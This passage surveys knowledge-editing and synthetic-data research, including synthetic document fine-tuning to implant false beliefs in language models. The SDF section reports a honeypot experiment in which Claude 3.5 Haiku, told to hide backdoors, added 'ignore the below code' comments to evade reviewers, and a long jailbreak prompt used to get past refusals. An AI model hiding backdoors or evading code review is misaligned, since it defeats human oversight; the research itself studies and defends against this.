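Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, compare both methods with a much simpler one. They wrote seven prompts, which ask the generator to:

- explain the key concepts
- draw up a mind map
- list implications
- write questions and answers that require critical thinking
- write a case study
- write a discussion between two readers
- explain the text as a teacher would

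Every document gets the same prompts, and each prompt produces an equal share of the text. The first test uses SEAL's setting of 200 SQuAD passages and 974 questions, with Qwen 2.5 7B as both generator and student. Tang and colleagues generated up to 3,200 texts per passage, for a total of 120 million tokens, about 4,000 times the length of the original passages.

| Training text | SQuAD accuracy |
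|---|---|
| None | 31.31% |
| SEAL | 74.23% |
| Paraphrases | 86.86% |
| Questions and answers | 89.63% |
| Active Reading | 90.25% |
| Seven prompts (SPA) | 91.27% |
| None, with the passage in the prompt | 91.38% |

The seven prompts beat Active Reading by about ten questions out of 974, which could be chance. SEAL's deficit is far too large to be due to chance.

With little text, however, SEAL was the most accurate. Tang and colleagues measured 58.2% accuracy for SEAL with five texts per passage, the number its developers had used, compared with 43.8% in the original paper. Their figure may have been higher because Tang and colleagues graded only the first paragraph of each answer. Untuned base models often answer correctly and then ramble, which can mislead the grader. By 27 texts per passage, the seven prompts had overtaken SEAL.

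### Why SEAL stops improving

SEAL's reward measures how much a model learns from one list. This is the right goal when the model will train on only a few lists, which explains the early lead. With thousands of lists, each one also needs to add something the others lack. The reward doesn't measure this, so a near copy of the best list scores as well as the original. Fine-tuning on the highest-scoring lists can therefore push the generator towards writing the same thing every time.

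Tang and colleagues found signs of this when they measured how far a standard compression program could shrink 105 texts about the same passage, since repetitive text shrinks more. SEAL's texts shrank by a factor of 19, compared with 9.0 for questions and answers, 5.1 for paraphrases, 4.4 for the seven prompts and 4.2 for Active Reading. SEAL's sentences also repeated the same grammatical patterns most often. The sample covered only five passages, but the difference is large.

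Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence that reinforcement learning caused the plateau. SPA's implications prompt is almost word for word the same as SEAL's. Without reinforcement learning, 22 million tokens from this prompt gave 85.5% accuracy, 11 points more than SEAL reached with 120 million. The list format therefore can't explain SEAL's low plateau. Variety doesn't explain every difference between methods, though, since questions and answers were more repetitive than paraphrases but scored higher.

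Reinforcement learning may be more useful for teaching a model to answer from its weights than for teaching it to write training text. Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge is Not Enough*, a separate group at Peking University, fine-tune a model on one set of passages and then use reinforcement learning to improve its answers about them. The difference between the weights after and before this second step is

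v = θ_RL − θ_SFT.

Tang and colleagues take v, the weight change from earlier reinforcement learning, and add it to the weights of a model fine-tuned on new passages. This reached 56.9% on SQuAD, compared with SEAL's 47.0%, without any reinforcement learning on the new passages. They chose simple addition because the weight changes from fine-tuning and from reinforcement learning point in nearly unrelated directions. Some of the gain may come from the form of the answers, since a model that has learned to answer and stop would also avoid the grading errors they describe.

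### What the implications prompt produced

Tang and colleagues also trained a separate model on 22 million tokens from each prompt alone.

| Prompt | SQuAD accuracy |
|---|---|
| Key concepts | 78.95% |
| Mind map | 81.93% |
| Case study | 83.57% |
| Teacher's explanation | 83.68% |
| Discussion | 84.29% |
| Critical-thinking questions | 84.70% |
| Implications | 85.52% |
| All seven | 87.68% |

The results don't clearly show that training on consequences works best. With 974 questions, each score has a standard error of about one point, so the top five prompts are hard to rank. Removing prompts one after another moved the score up and down, with no clear trend. Implications and critical-thinking questions together reached 88.19%, slightly more than all seven prompts, but did slightly worse than the full set on longer documents.

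The generated text is a bigger problem for that conclusion. One passage describes Sunnyside, a neighbourhood of Fresno, California. Parts of it lie in the city, but much of it is a "county island". A real implication would be that many residents depend on the county for services that the city provides elsewhere. The published example of the implications prompt lists eight items, and nearly all restate the passage, such as that Chestnut Avenue bounds Sunnyside to the west. The critical-thinking prompt came closer to a real implication, with an answer about how local government and services might differ.

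Some of the other text added or distorted facts, although the prompts for base models usually forbid outside information. The key-concepts example describes Fresno as California's fifth-largest city, which the passage doesn't mention. It also presents two of Sunnyside's main roads as its boundaries.

SQuAD doesn't test whether a model learned the consequences of a passage, because every answer is a stretch of the passage itself. Training on paraphrases alone closed 92% of the gap between the untrained model and the same model with the passage in its prompt. The more elaborate methods could then improve mostly by recalling stated facts more reliably. SEAL's comparison of prompts fits this, since asking for rewrites worked better than asking for implications. Writing down consequences may still be useful, and a test such as MQuAKE, where the answer isn't in the edited sentence, could rank the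 prompts quite differently.

### Longer documents and linked news stories

Tang and colleagues ran two harder tests. The first was on QuALITY, where they used the same articles and the same amount of synthetic text as the EntiGraph study, 455 million tokens. The second was on MultiHop-RAG, which has 609 news articles and questions that draw on several of them. There they gave each method 15 million tokens of text.

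| Training text | QuALITY, Llama 3 8B | MultiHop-RAG, Qwen 2.5 7B | MultiHop-RAG, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3% | 60.9% | 73.2% |
| Questions and answers | 52.3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Active Reading | 51.8% | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| EntiGraph | 56.2% | 85.4% | 84.3% |
| Seven prompts | 57.0% | 86.6% | 88.4% |

The seven prompts scored highest each time, but their lead over EntiGraph on QuALITY is small. When Tang and colleagues retrained models on both sets of text, the lead was 1.4 points with one group's training code and 2.1 with the other's. EntiGraph's text came from GPT-4 Turbo, while the other methods used gpt-oss-120b, an open model that costs about a fiftieth as much to run. In a smaller test with questions and answers, gpt-oss-120b's text was clearly worse than GPT-4 Turbo's (47.5% against 53.0%), so the seven prompts had made up for a weaker model.

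The choice of generator mattered about as much as a large increase in text. At 27 million tokens, the seven prompts gave 52.3% with gpt-oss-120b and 55.5% with GPT-4o. Reaching 57.0% with gpt-oss-120b, the cheaper model, took 17 times as much text. A developer therefore has to weigh the price per token against the number of tokens needed and the cost of training on them.

Active Reading did no better than questions and answers on QuALITY, even though it had led by at least 15 points on SimpleWikiQA. To find out why, Tang and colleagues took five of the articles and trained a separate model on the text from each strategy. Some of the generator's strategies worked well, but many left the model about as accurate as before training or less accurate. Text from the seven prompts led to higher average accuracy on all five articles. Lin and colleagues had tested Active Reading on Wikipedia facts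 and financial filings, so strategies that suit reference material may suit stories and essays less well.

MultiHop-RAG may not test consequences, because Llama answered 73% of the questions correctly with no articles and no training. One question describes a company by its holdings of a cryptocurrency, its dealings with a related firm and its role as a market maker. The answer is Alameda Research, a trading firm tied to the collapsed exchange FTX, which a model could know from pretraining. Because every clue describes the same company, recognising one of them may be enough. In contrast, the question about the capital of Stephen Hawking's new home country requires the model to identify the country first. The improvement to 88% shows that Llama learned from the articles, but it may have combined few facts to answer the questions.

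### Letting a model design the training data

In all these studies, people designed the procedure for writing the text. *AutoDataBench* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether current language models can design the procedure themselves. The student is Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model pretrained only on text from before 1931, so almost any later event is new to it.

A data-designer model turns Wikipedia text into questions and answers, using a small Qwen model for bulk writing. The designer submits up to 10,000 examples at a time, and Talkie trains on them by off-policy context distillation with forward KL. The designer then receives the test score, revises the data and tries again, for up to 20 rounds within 24 hours. The test has 1,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 for each decade from the 1930s to the 2020s. A separate test covers facts from before 1931.

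| Data designer | New facts, mean of three runs | Old facts |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.1% | 47.8% |
| Human-designed rules | 48.4% | 48.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48.4% | 49.4% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 50.4% | 47.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 54.1% | 47.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 54.4% | 47.7% |
| Claude-4.7 | 54.9% | 50.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.6% | 47.2% |
| Kimi-3 | 60.6% | 48.7% |

Six of the seven models beat the human-designed data, but that was a weak baseline because it was built by selecting examples with keywords and rules, not by writing them with a language model. Some designers' scores also varied between runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 57.3% in one run and about 44% in the other two. The scores for new facts are probably somewhat inflated, because the designers got feedback on the same questions used for their final score, and Yuan and colleagues report the best round of each run. Every tested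 fact has direct support in a Wikipedia summary, so the benchmark measures how well a designer teaches stated facts.

In its best run, Kimi-3 first wrote up to ten different questions about each source. It then kept five and replaced the rest with paraphrases of those five, and accuracy rose from 58.9% to 61.5%. With a fixed number of examples, stating fewer facts in more ways apparently worked better. But Kimi-3 also chose which questions to keep, so better questions may explain part of the improvement.

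## Fine-tuning on synthetic documents to implant a belief

EntiGraph, Active Reading and the other methods for expanding documents need a source text. A false claim usually has none, so researchers who want a model to accept one must generate the training text from scratch. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), in which researchers generate thousands of documents that treat a chosen claim as true, then train a model on them as if they were more pretraining data. In the paper, a model believes a claim if it consistently behaves as though the claim were true.

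False claims are a demanding test of propagation because the model has to use the claim in tasks that do not mention it, even though much of what it learned in pretraining supports the true answer.

### Why researchers implant false claims

Most of the team works at Anthropic, and the uses they have in mind are in AI safety:

- Researchers sometimes train a model to misbehave so that they can study it. Such a model may need particular beliefs about itself or its situation.
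- False information about dangerous subjects could overwrite what a model knows, so that anyone who gets past its safeguards receives useless instructions.
- A false belief could lead a misaligned model, one with goals its developers do not want, to do something easy to detect. Researchers call such a trap a honeypot.
- A misaligned model with wrong beliefs about a laboratory's security and monitoring would be easier to control.

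Wang and colleagues tried two of these uses on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained it on false instructions for four dangerous activities, then used a very long prompt to get past its refusals. The model almost always gave the false instructions, such as a Molotov cocktail recipe that used orange juice and baking soda.

In the honeypot experiment, synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) implanted the claim that human reviewers always skip code below a comment such as "ignore the below code". When told to hide backdoors in its code, the model then sometimes added such comments, even though it recognised the claim as false when it considered the question directly. Putting the claim in the prompt also worked, so this experiment did not need SDF.

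The researchers advise caution about using SDF outside the laboratory. Current models often express discomfort at the idea of learning false information, and models that come to expect false information may stop trusting what people tell them. If a developer does use SDF on a widely deployed model, the researchers recommend disclosing this to the model and the public.

### From one description to 40,000 documents

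Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, adapted this procedure and tested it in much more detail. One of their claims is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450 °F (232 °C). The usual temperature is 350 °F (177 °C). The procedure has six steps:

1. The researchers start from a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. It includes background, supporting reasoning and possible consequences.
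2. A language model lists kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers.
3. It turns each kind into more specific ideas.
4. It writes full documents from these ideas, at about 500 tokens each.
5. It critiques and revises each document, removing contradictions and placeholders such as "[Name Here]".
6. The researchers put the same short tag in front of every document, mix 40,000 documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and train the target model on the mixture with LoRA.

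The documents for one claim total about 20 million tokens. Generating them cost roughly $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or $16 with GPT-4.1 nano.

The long description is necessary because a false claim does not determine its own consequences. If gravity followed an inverse-cube law, the Earth's year might have a different length, or some other mechanism might keep it the same. Without a shared description, the documents could contradict each other on such points. But the documents can also repeat consequences stated in the description, so a model trained on them can later give some of those consequences without working them out.

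### Keeping the claim out of other answers

The tag and the web pages are meant to stop the model from overusing the claim. One of the claims concerns Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, the model brings up Relyvrio when a user asks what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy.

This happens because all the generated documents are about one subject, so a model trained only on them can lower its loss by predicting that subject everywhere. With the tag, the model can learn to predict the subject only after the tag. The training loss excludes the tag, so the model does not learn to write it. The web pages add examples of text on other subjects, without the tag. Padmanabhan and colleagues excluded the words before an entity's name from their loss for a similar reason.

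In normal use the tag is absent, and the model brings up the claim much less often but still believes it. However, the final models still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model did, and they often named the implanted claim when the researchers asked whether they had any surprising beliefs. Words expressing surprise were far more common in the synthetic documents than in web text, which probably explains why that question revealed the claim.

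The researchers also told models that they had recently learned some false information, and asked what it might be. In other runs, the researchers called the information true. The models named the implanted claim at similar rates in both cases, so they were probably naming whatever was most prominent rather than detecting a falsehood.

### Using the claim in other tasks

In their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues implant 24 claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. They sort the claims into four levels of plausibility.

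| Grade | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | 5 | Assad's government crushed an uprising in December 2024 |
| Event before the training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in August 2022 |
| Subtle falsehood | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Egregious falsehood | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |

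The cake claim is in the last group. Besides SDF, the researchers tested prompting and AlphaEdit, a local weight edit. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive prompts per claim, and the researchers kept the one that produced the most belief on one of their tests.

Three tests check whether a model uses the claim without being asked about it. The first uses practical tasks, which might include writing code for a smart oven or a web page with a cake recipe. The second consists of questions about causal implications, the direct consequences of the claim, such as safety rules for hot equipment in a commercial bakery. The third uses Fermi estimates, rough calculations built from several assumed quantities. The model might estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run.

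Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer matched the false world or the real one, and the researchers dropped ambiguous answers. Both SDF and prompting led Llama to use the claims in all three tests, although rates on the practical tasks were low for egregious claims. AlphaEdit largely failed all three tests. Even before fine-tuning, the model sided with many of the false claims about events after its training data ended. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, so the false versions, in which those events did not happen, seemed more likely.

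The rates from different tests are not directly comparable because the judge's instructions differ. In the practical tasks, the judge marks an answer that shows no specific knowledge of either world as ambiguous, and that answer is excluded from the rate. In the questions about implications, an answer that leaves out the false claim usually counts for the real world. Leaving out the false claim can therefore lower the score on the implication questions without affecting the score on the practical tasks.

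For the Fermi estimates, the judge looks for specific false details, not just a number that leans in the expected direction. One false claim is that traders unconsciously favour prices that match Fibonacci ratios. The description credits this claim to Elena Marconi and mentions brain scans by James Chen, both invented researchers. When asked to estimate tuition revenue from courses that combine psychology and finance, the SDF model cited Chen's scans as a reason for the courses' growth. This shows that the model could recall the claim in a distant context, but not that it calculated how the claim changes the revenue.

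Although the documents were all in English, SDF models gave the false answers about as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English.

### When someone challenges the belief

Prompting did as well as synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) on practical use of the implanted claim, but much worse when the researchers challenged the model. They told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, had it look for errors in a text that supported the claim, and had Claude argue against the claim over four turns.

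| Challenge | SDF | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that it had learned something false | Belief falls slightly | Belief falls substantially |
| Critique of a supporting text | Usually misses the error, except with the least plausible claims | Belief falls substantially |
| Debate | Keeps most beliefs | Often gives them up |

Beliefs implanted with AlphaEdit also failed under pressure. In the Kansas example, the implanted claim was that voters had passed the amendment by 52% to 48%, when they had actually rejected it. After the warning, the SDF model repeated the false result, while the prompted and AlphaEdit models gave the correct one.

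The warning may be a harsher test for prompting than for SDF, because a prompted model can follow it by ignoring the persuasive text in its prompt and relying on what its weights contain. An SDF model has no such text to ignore. This difference matters for the intended uses, but it also means the test partly measures where the claim is stored.

The implanted belief held up better against arguments than against search results. In the published debate about Kansas, Claude mostly asks how such a narrow win could have had such quick legal effects, and the SDF model can answer that with details from its training. But when the researchers simulated a web search that returned a full description of the real facts, belief fell substantially. A search that returned the false description similarly shifted the untrained model toward the false belief, so models seem to defer to an authoritative document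 whichever side it supports. An implanted belief may therefore not last in an agent that reads the web.

The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3 32B, which can reason at length before answering, and instructed it to look for contradictions. Reasoning for up to 1,200 tokens did not consistently reduce its belief in the claims, and it switched between accepting and rejecting a claim partway through in at most 10% of cases. One response stated that 350 °F is common advice for cakes but then chose 450 °F. Current models may lack training in questioning their own beliefs.

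### Looking for the belief inside the model

A model could also act on a claim while its internal activations still represent the claim as false. Slocum and colleagues tested for this with probes, simple classifiers that try to tell true statements from false ones using those activations. They trained the first set of probes on 200 ordinary statements, such as one about whether an airline is a company. They then applied the probes to pairs of statements, one matching the implanted claim and one matching the truth.

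After either prompting or SDF, the probes usually classified the implanted statement as true and the correct one as false, except with the most egregious claims. Prompted models passed this test but gave up their beliefs easily, so passing it is weak evidence of a lasting belief.

In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a single Llama 3.1 8B model, and added 20 subjects on which they had not trained it. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. The implanted true claims make it harder for the probe to succeed by detecting synthetic training alone. The probe identified most of the false claims, but it missed all five about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

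Detection does not prove that the model disbelieves the implanted fact, because the probe may use other features of the training text. The researchers found that it relied on features for false statements and hypothetical scenarios, but also on some that distinguish normal things from unusual ones. These last features may reflect words expressing surprise in the documents.

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, which replicates some of Wang and colleagues' results, calls measurement the core problem in this area. It argues that a model has a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than a single belief to check.

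### Claims that contradict basic knowledge

Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two masses as F = Gm₁m₂/r², so doubling the distance r divides the force by four. The implanted version is F = Gm₁m₂/r³, so doubling the distance would divide the force by eight. After fine-tuning on synthetic documents, Llama used the false formula to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to critique a text that contained the false formula, it identified the error.

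Wang and colleagues had found the same split in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It used the implanted inverse-cube law in a physics problem, but recognised the real law when its prompt described both worlds. This side-by-side comparison was their strictest test, and belief on it fell steadily as claims became less plausible. In the later study, neither SDF nor prompting did well on this test with egregious claims. A model's correct use of an implanted claim therefore does not show that training replaced its older knowledge. The model can retain both formulas, and the question affects which one it uses.

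The plausibility of a false claim can partly predict whether fine-tuning will implant it. Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave, before fine-tuning, to answers that fit each false claim. Across the 24 claims, this predicted success fairly well, with r² near 0.6 on most tests. The model's own rating of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted success less well.

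Less plausible claims also need more text. Models usually came to believe plausible claims after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and repeating a smaller set for the same number of training steps worked about as well as using new documents. Repetition worked less well for egregious claims. For the claim about code comments, belief on open-ended questions was 80% after training on 40,000 different documents and 50% after training for equally long on 2,000.

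### Was the comparison with AlphaEdit fair?

AlphaEdit is designed for short facts with one subject and one object. The cake temperature fits this form, with 350 °F as the old object and 450 °F as the new one, but most of a universe context does not. Slocum and colleagues therefore split each description into clauses, turned each clause into a separate sentence, and had Claude rewrite the sentences in the form AlphaEdit needs.

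A short edit such as "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" does not specify which amendment, so the model cannot connect it with the other edits. A longer sentence identifies the amendment, but AlphaEdit uses the model's internal representation at the subject's last token, which also reflects the preceding words, so the edit depends partly on the wording. The researchers tried several ways of writing the edits, and giving AlphaEdit more rewrites of each clause did not consistently help.

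SDF clearly works better than AlphaEdit for implanting a whole narrative, but the comparison is weaker evidence of how AlphaEdit would do with a single short fact. SDF had thousands of documents that applied the claim in different situations, while AlphaEdit had rewritten clauses, so the comparison also doesn't show how much of SDF's advantage comes from the training text and how much from the way the weights change.

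The researchers usually trained LoRA matrices of rank 64, where the rank limits how many independent directions a weight change can have. With rank 1, the smallest possible, synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) did much worse after one pass through the documents but produced strong belief after ten. ROME also makes a rank-1 change, but to only one matrix. So a simple change to each matrix can implant a belief, given enough training on the documents.

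### What makes the documents effective

Document variety had the clearest effect on propagation. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At the lowest setting, the training text consisted of paraphrases of the universe context. More variety made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions about the claim, but greatly improved its results on tests where it had to use the claim elsewhere.

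This also explains why Wang and colleagues found little difference between paraphrases and documents in an earlier comparison. Models trained on a million tokens of either did about equally well on the side-by-side test, but that test presents the claim directly, so it would miss an advantage in other tasks.

The later experiment's results agree with O'Neill and colleagues' finding that varied training examples help a model use a fact. But varied documents probably also state more of the claim's consequences, and the researchers did not measure how many. A document about bakery safety might mention burns from 450 °F ovens, which would help the model answer the question about safety rules. The gain could come from the model integrating the claim better, from its having already seen the answers, or from both.

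The researchers had Claude revise a set of poor documents in different ways. Making the documents consistent with the universe context helped substantially, and so did stating its content more directly. Making them more realistic helped much less. It made no difference whether the documents cited famous people and institutions, invented ones or none.

A mistake in the original study supports the idea that consistency matters. Wang and colleagues first reported that revising the documents greatly increased belief. In June 2025, they found that the model writing the first drafts had not received the universe context, so some drafts contradicted it. After they fixed this, revision helped only modestly.

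Realism matters little, and even labelling the documents as false had limited effect. Slocum and colleagues opened every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, the notice also explained which parts were false. The notices reduced belief in egregious claims but hardly changed belief in the others. Llama could recognise such documents as untrustworthy when asked, but it still learned from them.

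One version did prevent belief entirely. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which the prompt contained the false description, identified it as false and told the model to pretend it was true. When they later removed the prompt, the belief was gone. They suggest the model learned to play a role. The contextual shadowing that Park and colleagues found could also contribute, since the description in the prompt makes the answers easy to predict. Shadowing is probably not the full explanation, because the longer notices also summarised the description but were much less effective at preventing belief.

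Implanting one claim can also shift beliefs that should stay the same. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* uses probes to test whether training on a claim, such as the discovery of a new planet in 2025, changes related beliefs, such as whether astronomy textbooks will be updated. In a 3-billion-parameter model, related beliefs shifted in the expected direction, but unrelated ones shifted too. An 8-billion-parameter model kept its unrelated beliefs more stable, but its related beliefs did not always change to fit the claim.

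### One model for many claims

SDF needs a new training run for every set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe any claim placed between special tags in its prompt. Each training example was a claim inside the tags, followed by a document that treated the claim as true. The loss was computed only on the document. At test time, the tags contained a claim that was not in the training data.

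This deliberately uses contextual shadowing. Because the claim is in the prompt, the model can learn to rely on the tags without storing each claim in its weights. The researchers chose a learning rate that raised belief when the claim was in the tags but left it unchanged when the tags were absent.

The "belief rate" is the share of responses that act on the claim without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions about new claims, the rate for Qwen3 8B rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. Part of such a gain comes from the model no longer citing the prompt. In a smaller experiment with 40 training claims and up to 500 documents for each, the share of responses that acted on the claim rose from 0.30 to 0.57, and the share that did so without citing the prompt rose from 0.08 to 0.32.

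The model did nearly as well on causal implications and Fermi estimates as separate SDF models, each trained on one claim, except with events dated after its training data ended. It did worse than those models on the push-back test, but better than the original model with the same prompt. In this test, the user asks about the claim, then asks whether the model is sure, and finally says that authoritative sources state the opposite. A belief counts as held only if the model asserts the claim in all three answers.

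Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the claim without citing its prompt. The model did better under push-back, but still worse than separate SDF models. The reward was nearly the same as their measure of belief, so the model may have learned to hide where the claim came from without believing it more.

The shared model, trained on many tagged claims, had one advantage in specificity. It kept most of its ability to tell 24 real things from 24 fictional or invented ones, such as a made-up river, while training on a single claim with SDF damaged this ability.

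## Training local weight edits to carry over to consequences

Synthetic documents can teach a model to use a new claim in other tasks. The alternative is to change how weight edits are computed, since the equations in ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit have no term for a fact's consequences. If a better calculation could derive those consequences from a single sentence, developers would not need to generate text for each new fact.

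### Why an edit reaches aliases but not implications

Park, Kim and Jo (2025) compared three local editing methods on 100 edits to popular entities from RippleEdits. Their method, SUIT, refines AlphaEdit by removing from the subject's key the features that many entities share, so that an edit disturbs other subjects less.

| Type of question | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject aliasing | 13.1% | 100% | 100% |
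| Logical generalisation | 18.8% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| Compositionality I | 25.6% | 48.2% | 49.7% |
| Compositionality II | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preservation | 7.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Relation specificity | 22.0% | 59.7% | 50.0% |

AlphaEdit and SUIT answered every alias question correctly but missed at least 74% of the questions on logical generalisation. ROME's equation suggests why. For any key k′ other than the edited subject's key k₁, the edit changes the matrix's output by

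(Ŵ − W)k′ = s · (v₁ − Wk₁), where s = (C⁻¹k₁)ᵀk′ / ((C⁻¹k₁)ᵀk₁).

The edit always adds the same vector, scaled by s, a measure of how closely k′ resembles k₁. AlphaEdit and SUIT measure resemblance differently, but a single edit to one matrix has the same form. If the model has already learned that Prince Roger Nelson is Prince, the two names probably have similar keys, so s is close to 1 and the alias gets nearly the full change. A question about the alias also has the same answer as the edit. In the test sample that Liu and colleagues examined, the answer to every alias question appeared word for word in the edited sentence.

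A question about Nicholas Carminowe's siblings has a different key, so s is probably small. Even a large s would not help, because the added vector makes the model more likely to output "Nicholas Carminowe", and the correct answer is "Prince".

All three methods scored zero on questions about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, which don't name Prince but also have the edited object as their answer. The edits change early layers, where the model may not yet have identified the founder as Prince.

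The sample is too small to rank the methods. If each score came from 100 independent questions, the standard error on logical generalisation would be about four points, so SUIT's lead over AlphaEdit could easily be due to chance. Scores of exactly 0% and 100% suggest that some rows contain few questions. The benchmark's standard procedure also drops questions when the edit fails or the model lacks a required fact, so the methods may have been scored on different questions.

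MEMIT's alias score of 13.1% looks especially unreliable. Dong and colleagues tested MEMIT on the same part of RippleEdits with Llama 3 8B and got 75.7% on aliases, though their logical generalisation score of 18.6% was almost the same as the one here. MEMIT also lost nearly all the facts it should have preserved in the 100-edit sample, so that run probably had a more general problem.

There is better evidence for the gap between aliases and implications, which also appears with methods other than local edits. When Dong and colleagues used LoRA to train Llama on the edited fact alone, the model scored 99.0% on aliases but 23.7% on logical generalisation.

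### Learning how to change the weights

The second network in Liu and colleagues' method, PropMEND, is called a hypernetwork because its output changes another network's weights. Its training repeats these steps over thousands of facts:

1. The language model processes a new fact, such as the story about Adam Jacobson, and the training procedure computes the gradient of the ordinary next-word loss. Continued pretraining would use this gradient directly.
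2. The hypernetwork transforms the gradient into a different weight change.
3. The procedure applies that change to the language model.
4. The changed model answers questions about consequences, such as the currency of the country where Jacobson was born. It also answers an unrelated question, on which its predictions should stay the same.
5. The procedure adjusts the hypernetwork to improve these results, restores the language model's original weights and moves on to another fact.

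The hypernetwork's loss is

L = −(c/P) · Σᵢ ln p_W̃(aᵢ | qᵢ) + D_KL(p_W(· | x) ‖ p_W̃(· | x)),

where W and W̃ are the weights before and after the change, qᵢ and aᵢ are the P questions and answers about consequences, x is an unrelated question, and c balances the two goals. Once training is over, the hypernetwork needs only the new fact. It computes the change without any questions or generated text.

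A hypernetwork that worked on whole gradients would be impractically large, so this one works on their factors. For a single token, the gradient for a weight matrix W is the product δuᵀ, where u is the matrix's input and δ is the gradient with respect to its output. The hypernetwork turns u and δ into new vectors ũ and δ̃, and the matrix becomes W − αδ̃ũᵀ, where α is a learned step size. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 4,000 columns, the hypernetwork handles 5,000 numbers instead of 4 million. With several tokens, the procedure adds up their changes.

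The new vectors also let the hypernetwork control which inputs the edit affects. For an input k′, the edit changes the output by −α(ũᵀk′)δ̃, so ũ determines which inputs trigger the change and δ̃ determines what is added to the output. ROME sets both vectors using the subject's key and the stated answer, while PropMEND learns from examples of consequences how to set them.

Most of PropMEND's gain comes from training on questions about each fact's consequences. The method builds on MEND, a 2022 method by Eric Mitchell and colleagues that trains the hypernetwork on paraphrases of each fact. When Liu and colleagues replaced the questions about consequences with paraphrases in a version of PropMEND that edits five layers, accuracy on joined questions fell from 56.7% to 10.6%, compared with 8.0% for the unedited model.

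### Facts and relations the hypernetwork has not seen

Liu and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on 3,686 edits from RippleEdits and tested it on 500 others, using a small Llama model. On propagation questions whose answer is not in the edited sentence, PropMEND raised accuracy from 9.2% to 22.4%, the same accuracy the model reaches with the fact in its prompt. MEMIT, the next best editing method, reached 12.7%.

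Some of this gain may not be propagation. PropMEND also raised accuracy on questions the edit should not affect, from 27.7% to 35.4% when the answer was not in the edited sentence. The new fact can't help with those questions, so the hypernetwork's updates probably improved the model in a more general way, such as making it better at answering this kind of question.

The stories about invented people and companies allow a more careful test of the method because Liu and colleagues could withhold certain real entities, certain relations or both from the hypernetwork's training. They also trained a larger hypernetwork on 30,000 stories instead of 4,000. It had 3.4 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the language model it edited.

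| Test stories | Before | MEMIT | PropMEND | Larger PropMEND | Story in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar entities and relations | 8.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 98.5% | 63.1% |
| New entities | 6.8% | 16.1% | 34.7% | 42.2% | 59.4% |
| New relations | 10.5% | 13.9% | 33.3% | 42.9% | 58.6% |
| New entities and relations | 9.1% | 9.6% | 17.7% | 17.8% | 51.9% |

The first row is good evidence that the way the update is calculated matters. Continued pretraining on the same bare stories reached only 12.0%, so one short text can be enough to teach consequences if the update is right. PropMEND also did about twice as well as MEMIT when either the entities or the relations were new.

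The last row shows how much the method depends on its earlier training. With more than seven times as many stories and a much larger hypernetwork, accuracy rose by 34.5 points on familiar material and by 0.1 points when both entities and relations were new. Because the dataset uses only 189 real entities and 38 relations, a hypernetwork could learn that a birth in the United States goes with the dollar, English and Washington, and write these answers into the weights directly.

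The larger version's 98.5% on the joined questions supports that explanation. Before any edit, the language model correctly answered only 91.2% of the simpler questions about the old facts that the joined questions depend on, such as which currency the United States uses. The hypernetwork therefore probably supplied some of the missing answers.

PropMEND still needs broad data, but it uses that data before it is given the new fact. Liu and colleagues compared it only with baselines trained on the stated facts, not with fine-tuning on generated text. Its large lead over continued pretraining therefore does not show that it would beat training on written-out implications.

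### Editing the implied facts too

Dong and colleagues' ChainEdit inserts implied facts along with an edit. To find rules for deriving these facts, they sampled 10,000 examples of each relation from Wikidata and looked for other paths that often connect the same pairs. For example, the spouse of a person's father is often the person's mother. This produced 3,120 candidate rules. A language model judged which ones usually hold, and the researchers made the final selection by hand.

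In ChainEdit's worked example, an edit makes Carol the father of Alice, whose mother is recorded as Rose. An ordinary edit would leave Rose as the mother. ChainEdit matches the edit to the rule that a father's spouse is the child's mother, then queries the language model for Carol's spouse. The model returns "Mary", and ChainEdit inserts two facts together, that Alice's father is Carol and that her mother is Mary.

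Rules do not always determine what should change. If Alice becomes Ben's sibling, the rule that siblings share a father could mean changing Alice's father to Ben's or Ben's father to Alice's. ChainEdit can represent both possibilities, but something else has to choose between them.

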